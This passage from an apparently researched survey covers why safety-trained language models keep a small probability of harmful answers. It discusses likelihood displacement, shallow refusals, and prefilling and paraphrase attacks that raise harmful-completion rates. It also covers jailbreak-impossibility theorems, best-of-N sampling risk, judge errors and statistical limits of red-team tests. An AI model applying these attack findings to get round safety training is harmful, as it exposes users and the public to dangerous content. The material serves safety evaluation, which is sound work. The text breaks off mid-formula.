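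Training a model to prefer some answers over others can lower the probability of the preferred answers, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a reworded refusal, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt that asked for a one-token answer agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

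Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make an unwanted answer more likely because of how the network computes logits. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the network's internal representation of the context. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that representation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels much of what the words have in common, including their negative meaning. Any token whose vector lies along the remaining direction gains probability, even if it means the opposite of "No". Razin and colleagues derive this in a simplified model that treats the internal representations as freely adjustable. They find a similar effect for longer answers when the network represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly.

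Safety training can easily produce such pairs. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from two chat models, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. The models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates also fell on prompts held back for testing. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most dissimilar answers prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves models in general use, which suggests that the displacement is usually benign there.

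*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related problem called the squeezing effect. When training pushes down one token, the gradient through the softmax raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. After one large gradient step (a step size of 1 on the logits), the probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The last token has lost less than one percentage point, while the most likely token has gained more than ten, mostly from the two in between.

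Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple one-token classifier, training against an output always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. They also find that this effect tends to be stronger when the rejected output is already unlikely. Further training against a rare harmful answer therefore removes little probability from that answer but shifts a lot among the others. This could improve safety if the most likely answer is a refusal, but worsen it if that answer complies with a dangerous request.

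*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but the experiments suggest that it can have different causes. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be worst when the answers were written by people or other models, because the model being trained may assign them very low probability. Razin and colleagues used refusals generated by the model itself, but training on them still did serious damage because the answers in each pair were too similar.

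### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

Safety training changes the start of an answer much more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions. It measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the pretrained model did.

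Even without safety training, a pretrained model rarely answers harmfully when someone else starts its answer with a refusal. The pretrained Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of test instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. When the researchers instead started the safety-trained chat models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

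Qi and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training data. People who write example refusals don't normally start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what would follow.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. Once a response begins with "I cannot", a pretrained model already gives the later refusal tokens a high probability. The gradient on a correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so these later tokens produce a smaller gradient. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient at late positions becomes small, under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, if the pretrained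 model is almost certain of each late token. In their measurements, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off far from certainty. Values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, but they still leave the gradient at half its maximum. The theory therefore explains why training concentrates on the opening but doesn't show that later tokens go untrained.

In the earlier example of answers that open with "Sure", the query risk was the chance of that opening multiplied by the chance that the instructions follow it. Shallow training lowers the first chance far more than the second, so a model that happens to sample "Sure" can still go on to give the instructions.

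Safety training's weaker effect on later tokens probably comes from common training methods rather than a fixed limit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers at each token. Averaged over three models, suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged curriculum, so even standard DPO had some effect on these later tokens.

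### Can a prompt always bring the behaviour back?

Some theorists argue that any remaining probability leaves a model open to attack. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the argument with a framework called behaviour expectation bounds. They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour, and study the expected score of the model's next sentence after a given prompt. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

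P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is distinguishable from P₊ by more than d nats on average, however long the text already is. (Wolf and colleagues write β for this quantity, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

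A prompt shifts the balance between the components in the same way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Each sentence of a prompt drawn from P₋ multiplies these odds by about eᵈ on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with a length of

(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences

brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, for any ε greater than zero.

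The prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad component much rarer adds only a little to it. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and d is between 5 and 20. Even at the values most favourable to the defender, an α of about 10⁻¹³ and a d of 5, seven sentences are enough for an ε of 0.1. Making the bad component another million times rarer would add only about three sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory, but for the guaranteed length to exceed 100 sentences at the same d, α would have to be below roughly 10⁻²¹⁵.

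Assuming a mixture requires little, since any distribution can be divided into better and worse parts. The other conditions are much stronger. The bad component has to behave badly after every prompt, including prompts designed to prevent it, and has to stay distinguishable from the good one indefinitely. The argument also depends on the user's text being evidence about which component is writing, whereas developers train chat models to distinguish the user's words from their own. Wolf and colleagues found the predicted effect in Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, sampled text from it and gave that text to the original as a prompt, and the original became disagreeable within a few sentences. But they tested attitudes such as agreeableness, and their results may not apply to a request for weapon instructions.

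Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They split a prompt into a concept, such as bomb-making, and a query, the words around it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that safety training doesn't eliminate the harmful ones. They count a prompt as a successful jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p, and assume that an attacker who rewrites the query can move the output distribution by up to a distance ε. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

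1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a_ε))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term a_ε grows with the attacker's reach and with the number of possible harmful answers. The term γₛ measures how heavily training has concentrated models in the region that the attacker can't move into harmful territory, compared with a uniform spread over all output distributions.

This theorem, which Su and colleagues title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", allows an exception. If training puts every model deep inside the safe region, the bound falls to zero or below and no longer guarantees an attacker any chance of success. Safety training aims to do this, so the theorem leaves open whether training can succeed.

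Su and colleagues also blame the KL penalty for keeping harmful answers in the support. They propose comparing the model's answer to a harmful prompt with the reference model's answer to a safer version of the prompt. Applying this change to DPO lowered the average attack success rate on one benchmark from 42.0% to 37.0%. The choice of reference therefore seems to matter, but most of the attacks that worked before still worked.

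### When a nonzero probability is too small to matter

A harmful output can be in a model's support, meaning its probability is above zero, and still be too unlikely to matter in practice. The support also includes the full text of a novel that nobody has written. A stranger who guesses a 128-bit encryption key at random has about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of getting it right, and banks reasonably ignore that risk. Su and colleagues concede in a footnote that training can push the probability of harmful answers close to zero. By their definition, an attacker at the threshold probability p needs about 1/p attempts for each harmful answer, so a p of one in a billion means a billion attempts.

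The expected number of incidents is what matters in ordinary use. At 2.5 billion messages a day, an average risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per message would produce one harmful response in about 1,100 years. If one message in 10,000 were instead a prompt with the 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ risk from the earlier example, we should expect about 42 harmful responses a year. Both models give harmful answers a nonzero probability, but only the second would produce them often enough to need attention.

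This reply is weaker when some users are attackers, because they can design prompts to raise the probability. A probability that is negligible on ordinary prompts can be large on these, and the results of Wolf and colleagues give some reason to expect such prompts to be short. The reply holds only if the probability is tiny on every prompt people will send, including those from attackers.

Safety training also doesn't guarantee a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵. Reinforcement learning acts directly only on behaviours that appear in training rollouts, so it has little direct effect on a behaviour expected less than about once across all the relevant rollouts. That threshold may be one in 100,000 or one in a few million. Generalisation could still push the probability many orders of magnitude lower, but we can't determine whether it has from the KL formula or the impossibility theorems.

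## How much harmful probability remains in safety-trained models?

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained open models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that chat models ought to refuse, such as help with fraud, harassment or violence. They added no jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once under argmax decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The benchmark's own judge, a small language model fine-tuned for grading, scored the answers. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

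| Model | One answer, argmax decoding | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts requests with any detectable risk, however small. A request with a query risk of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, but a person who asked once would almost certainly get a refusal. In a smaller run of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% of the requests harmfully at least once. So most of the requests counted in its 74% probably have a query risk below 1%.

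Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to 82% of requests, but the chance that it would answer one of these requests harmfully could still be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 10,000. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 answers to a request would all be harmless 5% of the time.

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. With 100 samples per request, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, at 17% against 11%, but the order reversed after about 1,000. Qwen seems to have more requests with a moderate risk, and Llama more with a very small risk. So Qwen could be riskier for users who ask once, and Llama riskier when an attacker can ask thousands of times.

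Argmax results vary between runs, even though argmax decoding is deterministic by definition. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the rounding errors enough to flip a near-tie between two tokens. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of argmax responses were identical from one run to the next, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests got more than one verdict over five argmax runs, though some of this variation was noise in the judge. The argmax figures for the four larger models in the table each represent one to five requests out of 313, so the differences among them mean very little.

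### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues then tested how much query risk depends on the exact wording of a request. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to write 25 paraphrases of each request, without telling it to make them more persuasive. It refused for four requests about biological hazards, leaving 309 requests. The researchers estimated the query risk of every version with importance sampling, which needs far fewer answers than direct sampling. Their results for two of the requests were as follows.

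| Subject of the request | Model | Risk of the original | Risk of the worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect somewhat. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, and an estimate as low as 5 in a trillion may only mean that the method missed the harmful answers the model does give. Angell and colleagues therefore checked the result by directly sampling 100 answers to each version of 100 requests, and the effect remained. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% for the original wording to 61% for the worst paraphrase with Llama-3.1-8B, from 5%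 to 31% with Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but a few softened it. In one request about disputing a card payment, the user admitted wanting to trick a shop, but the paraphrase left this out and asked for help to proceed legally. A model could reasonably treat those two requests differently. The results for the faithful paraphrases suggest that a benchmark with one wording per request is a poor measure of the risk from a whole topic, because real users will phrase the same question in many ways. Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for many prompts to predict the risk on unseen ones.

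### Unlearned facts that reappear

Researchers studying unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular information, had already found a similar gap between testing one answer and testing many. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) points out that developers usually test unlearning on the single answer that argmax decoding produces, but deploy models that sample. If the information is a password or a social security number, leaking it in a small fraction of answers can do as much damage as leaking it in every answer.

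They propose sampling many answers to each question and reporting an upper limit on the probability of a leak. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, they use the Clopper–Pearson limit from classical statistics. If S of n answers leak, the limit is the probability p that solves

P(S or fewer leaks in n answers | p) = α

where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, 1,024 answers without a leak give a limit of about 0.3%, and ten leaks among them give about 1.7%.

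Scholten and colleagues applied this to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten the books under argmax decoding, but under sampling the upper limit on leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. They also tested three small chat and base models on 100 harmful requests, with 1,024 answers to each. Average toxicity was higher under sampling than argmax decoding suggested.

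Some apparent leakage is guesswork. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured the chance that at least one of k answers reveals a fact the model should have forgotten. The facts concerned invented authors, so a model could know them only from its training. After unlearning with a widely used method called NPO, the chance was 20.6% for one answer and 74.5% for 128. However, a model that had never trained on the facts scored 16.9% and 62.2%, which must come from lucky guesses, such as naming the right field for an author's books, or from scoring errors. The difference between the two models, which could reflect real memory, is about 4 percentage points for one answer and 12 for 128.

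Other evidence suggests that unlearning often hides facts without removing them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that models that no longer answered a direct question could often still reveal the fact, especially when the question needed several steps of reasoning.

### Frontier models

The models in the 10,000-sample experiment are small by current standards, and none of them reasons at length before answering. The requests were deliberately harmful single messages, so the results don't measure the query risk of ordinary questions, or of long conversations in which a user can build up to a request. Larger models may refuse more reliably, and commercial products often add filters.

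Frontier models do well on standard tests of direct harmful requests. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had no violations in any of six categories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2%. They do worse when the failures are subtler. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that covers problems such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, tested seven frontier models three times on each prompt. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, and three prompts made every model fail in at least two of the three runs.

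Refusals also vary from one run to the next in recent commercial models. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was 87% to 89% consistent for Claude models and 75% consistent for GPT-5.2.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled more heavily, collecting 20 to 100 answers to each of about 225 prompts from four models, including GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. Under repeated sampling, failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between some models that had scored similarly on a three-answer test, and several models changed rank. Broadwater defines failure broadly and includes incoherent answers, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Angell and colleagues.

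Broadwater also reports that estimated failure probabilities rose with the number of samples per prompt, and concludes that small tests systematically underestimate risk. Small tests do underestimate the share of prompts with at least one failure, which rises with more samples, but the average failure rate has the same expected value with three samples as with 100.

None of these tests on commercial models sampled enough answers per prompt to measure a query risk far below 1%. Three runs of a prompt would miss a one-in-1,000 risk 99.7% of the time. The tests can identify prompts that fail often, but they can't establish whether the output tail of frontier models is much thinner than that of the small open models or fairly similar.

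### How much of the measured tail is real?

All these figures depend on a judge, and the choice of judge can change them a great deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2-7B to answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without jailbreaks and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They then counted the requests with at least one successful answer in several ways:

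- 100% when success meant only that an answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases
- 80% according to a trained classifier
- 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers
- about 42% when a researcher read answers by hand, using informal criteria

Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, but about half of the apparent successes were still successes when their content was checked. In the same team's main benchmark, where Llama 2-7B answered each unchanged request once, its success rate was zero by all three automatic methods. The model therefore probably does have a tail of harmful answers, but one about half the size that the crudest measure suggests.

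Repeated sampling also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If its errors are independent, it would falsely mark 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 answers per request. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless answers would falsely mark 63% of requests.

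False positives from the judge could explain much of the table from Angell and colleagues, but the result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much. If the judge had the same false-positive rate on every harmless answer, that rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, because at a higher rate the judge would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. At that rate, at least 68% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B would still have drawn a truly harmful answer, compared with the measured 74.0%. Phi-4's share could fall from 27.1% to 11%, and Olmo's could fall to zero.

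A constant false-positive rate is a strong assumption, because judges make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language models used as judges tend to overrate vague answers that agree to help but contain nothing useful. Angell and colleagues give as an example of harm an answer that first offers "general information" about how forged documents are produced, then warns that making them is often illegal. A model that often hedges like this would get more false flags than one that refuses flatly.

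*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined the same StrongREJECT judge more closely. People labelled 6,642 answers that this judge had flagged as harmful, most of them from jailbreak attempts, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges. The four did little better than chance, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. A second automatic judge therefore adds little once the first has flagged an answer. This error rate doesn't apply to answers in general, because the sample excluded all answers that the first judge had rated safe, including nearly all the plain refusals.

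Researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that a model has failed. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found, after people regraded 400 flagged answers, that false flags often affected repeated sampling less than single-answer testing, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers. This helps least with the rarest harmful outputs, where a request may have only one flagged answer among 10,000.

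Judges also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose language models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. If a judge misses that many, the measured probability of harmful outputs could be much lower than the real one.

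### When harm is rarer than judging errors

False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and that a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million answers we should expect:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Only about 1% of the flags are correct, so treating every flag as correct would give a query risk of one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high.

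*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, gives the general rule. For at least half of a judge's flags to be correct at a base rate π, the judge must be at least (1 − π)/π times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. This ratio is 99 at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of one in 100,000 it is about 100,000, so a judge that catches every harmful answer would need a false-positive rate of at most about one in 100,000.

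Published false-positive rates are far higher than that. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions, and the models flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. The figures in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* imply a rate of about 16% for the dedicated classifier. Judges should do far better on plain refusals, which make up most of the answers in a repeated-sampling experiment, but few researchers report a separate false-positive rate for them.

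A known error rate can in principle be subtracted. Nguyen and colleagues write the share of flagged answers as the true-positive rate times the share of harmful answers, plus the false-positive rate times the rest. Rearranging gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, however, a 10% error in the judge's false-positive rate would shift the estimate by about one in 10,000, ten times the rate we are trying to measure.

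Having people read the flagged answers would be more practical, since there are only about 1,010 per million. This removes the false positives but can't recover the harmful answers the judge missed. If the judge had missed three of the ten harmful answers, they would be among roughly 999,000 unflagged ones, and a reader who checked a random 1,000 of these would almost certainly find none.

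## How do small probabilities add up over millions of queries?

Suppose developers had a perfect judge and knew that every query carried the same risk p of a harmful response. Over n queries, they should expect n × p incidents. The chance of at least one incident is a different quantity. If the queries are independent of each other, it follows the same formula as the chance of at least one bad token in a response:

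chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the expected number.

| Expected incidents (n × p) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

At a risk of one in a million per query, the expected count over a million queries is 1. There is a 37% chance of no incidents, but the average is still 1 because there is also a 26% chance of two or more. When the expected count is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one incident. When it is large, that chance is so close to 100% that only the count is informative. In the earlier example of 2,500 incidents a day, a day with no incidents would essentially never happen. If the incidents were independent, the daily count would typically vary by about 50, the square root of 2,500.

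*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows this calculation from reliability engineering, which uses a part's failure rate to predict failures in service. Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial but calls this a practical approximation. If the trials are correlated, the formula for the chance of at least one incident no longer holds. The expected count is still n × p, and the chance of at least one incident cannot exceed that count.

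### The same average risk, spread differently

Real prompts differ in risk, but the expected number of incidents still depends only on their average risk, with each prompt weighted by how often people send it. If each query is drawn independently at random from the traffic, the chance of at least one incident also depends only on that average.

The chance of at least one incident can be lower when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly than when they send different prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. If a user sends 1,000 prompts, each picked at random, the chance of at least one incident is 63%. If the user instead picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times, the chance is 0.1%. The expected number of incidents is 1 in both cases, because the rare bad prompt would fail all 1,000 times.

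Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe less extreme variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. (They are unrelated to the mixture weight α and the penalty strength β in the discussion of safety training.) The density of prompts with query risk q is

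qᵅ⁻¹ · (1 − q)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β)

The Beta function B(α, β) is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1, so dividing by it makes the total probability one. The average risk is α/(α + β).

A prompt with risk q gives N harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. To average this over all prompts, we multiply it by the density and integrate. The extra factor just raises the exponent of 1 − q from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is B(α, β + N)/B(α, β). Therefore

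chance of at least one harmful answer in N = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

If α = 0.5 and β = 500, the average risk is almost exactly one in 1,000, but half of the prompts have a risk below about one in 2,200, and one prompt in 20 has a risk above about one in 260. For N = 1,000, the ratio of the two Beta functions is 0.577, so a randomly chosen prompt has about a 42% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If every prompt had the average risk, the chance would be 63%.

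| Answers to one prompt | Risk varies (α = 0.5, β = 500) | Every prompt has the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 100% |

The expected number of harmful answers is the same in both columns, but variation concentrates them on fewer prompts. After 1,000 answers, prompts that have failed at least once have failed an average of 2.4 times in the middle column and 1.6 times in the right-hand column. Low-risk prompts also take a very long time to fail. Once N is much larger than β, the share of prompts that have never failed shrinks in proportion to 1/Nᵅ. With α = 0.5, cutting that share by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many answers.

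Feng and colleagues mostly use a simpler formula based on this power law. They show that it is accurate to about one percentage point for N of at least 20 when α is below 1 and β is below 2, which was typical of their data. It is much less accurate for rare harms, where β is large, and gives 29% instead of 42% in the example above. Their correction replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 42% in the example.

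### Predicting many attempts from a few

Developers don't know α and β in advance. If they estimate each prompt's risk, q, from a small test and put it into 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, the result tends to be too low. A prompt that doesn't fail in 100 tries has an observed failure rate of zero, so the formula gives it a zero chance of ever failing. Overestimates for other prompts don't make up for this, because the curve flattens as q rises.

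*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates the bias in simulations and uses an unbiased alternative. If c of n answers were failures, the alternative gives the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n include at least one failure. With one failure in 100 answers and k = 50, the result is 50%, whereas the simple formula gives 39.5%. But this method doesn't work when k is larger than n.

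Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution to predict beyond the test. They collect n answers to each of K requests and count the failures, kᵢ, for request i. They then choose the α and β that make those counts most probable, by maximising

Σᵢ log B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) − K · log B(α, β)

A request with no failures is evidence of low risk here, but the fit doesn't force its risk to zero. Finally, they take the share of requests that failed at least once in the test, F, and extrapolate:

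predicted share after N attempts = 1 − (1 − F) · (n/N)ᵅ

If 60% of requests failed at least once in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 84%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, in 12 combinations of model, judge and method for getting around safety training. To establish the true rates, they collected 10,000 attempts per request. Using 100 of these, they predicted the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple formula. In the largest error, they predicted 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%. Most of the other errors were also underestimates.

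This is good accuracy, but the task was much easier than forecasting rare harm. The true shares after 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%, and the extrapolation covered only a factor of ten. The results don't show that the method would work for risks near one in a million. Jones and colleagues attempt longer extrapolations with extreme value theory, which focuses on the riskiest prompts.

The number of answers per prompt also affects how precise the estimate is. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 answers in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For rarer harms, more answers per prompt would probably work better, since ten answers to a prompt with a one in 10,000 risk will nearly always be harmless.

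The Beta distribution is assumed for convenience, and risk across prompts need not follow it. It fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found that fitting some data required adding a share of prompts at or near zero risk, and that even this extended model underestimated the failures in the data it was fitted to. Under a plain Beta distribution, every prompt eventually fails if it is repeated enough times, but if a share π of prompts has zero risk, the proportion that have failed levels off at 1 − π. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which used a Beta distribution for repeated attempts at coding and maths problems, similarly included a factor that caps the success rate. A small test can't easily distinguish a prompt with zero risk from one with a risk of one in a million, although only the second can produce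 failures at deployment scale.

### What a clean test rules out

When none of n independent trials fails, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

p ≈ 3/n

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, so the result is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million queries. It is equally compatible with none. For a limit of one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials, as in the earlier example of training rollouts.

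*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety tests in which testers try to elicit harmful output. The table gives a model's chance of passing without a single failure at different true failure rates. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
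|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues against dismissing such tests altogether. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is nearly worthless as evidence for choosing between those two rates. This seems to us an accurate description of current tests, which can rule out high failure rates but provide little evidence about rare failures.

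When a test does produce failures, the exact binomial interval, the two-sided version of this limit, gives the range of failure rates compatible with the count. All three tests in the next table have an observed failure rate of one in 1,000.

| Failures / trials | 95% interval for the true rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1,000 | 0.003% to 0.56% | about 100% |
| 10 / 10,000 | 0.048% to 0.18% | about 32% |
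| 100 / 100,000 | 0.081% to 0.12% | about 10% |

The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true rate. For direct sampling, which just draws answers and counts failures, it is

√((1 − p)/(n·p)) ≈ 1/√(expected number of failures)

Estimating a failure rate with a 10% relative error requires observing about 100 failures, however rare the behaviour is. If one answer in a million fails, a judge has to read about 100 million answers to find that many.

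All of these formulas need a clear definition of a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. The card reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. We therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to a user who asks once.

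*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reviewed zero and near-zero results from several developers and found similar problems. One result came from repeated runs of a single task. Others counted a task as a success if any of up to 30 attempts succeeded. The review adds that a reported 0% doesn't establish zero events unless the developer gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. Four failures in 1,000, for example, would round to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

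Even a correct interval applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that they differed considerably. Because the test sets are deliberately adversarial, it would be a mistake to estimate daily failures by multiplying a test's failure rate by ChatGPT's daily traffic.

### Correlated failures

Test prompts often come in families that share a template, and answers to the same prompt share its risk. Failures then cluster, and a test contains less information than its size suggests. The usual correction is the design effect:

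design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

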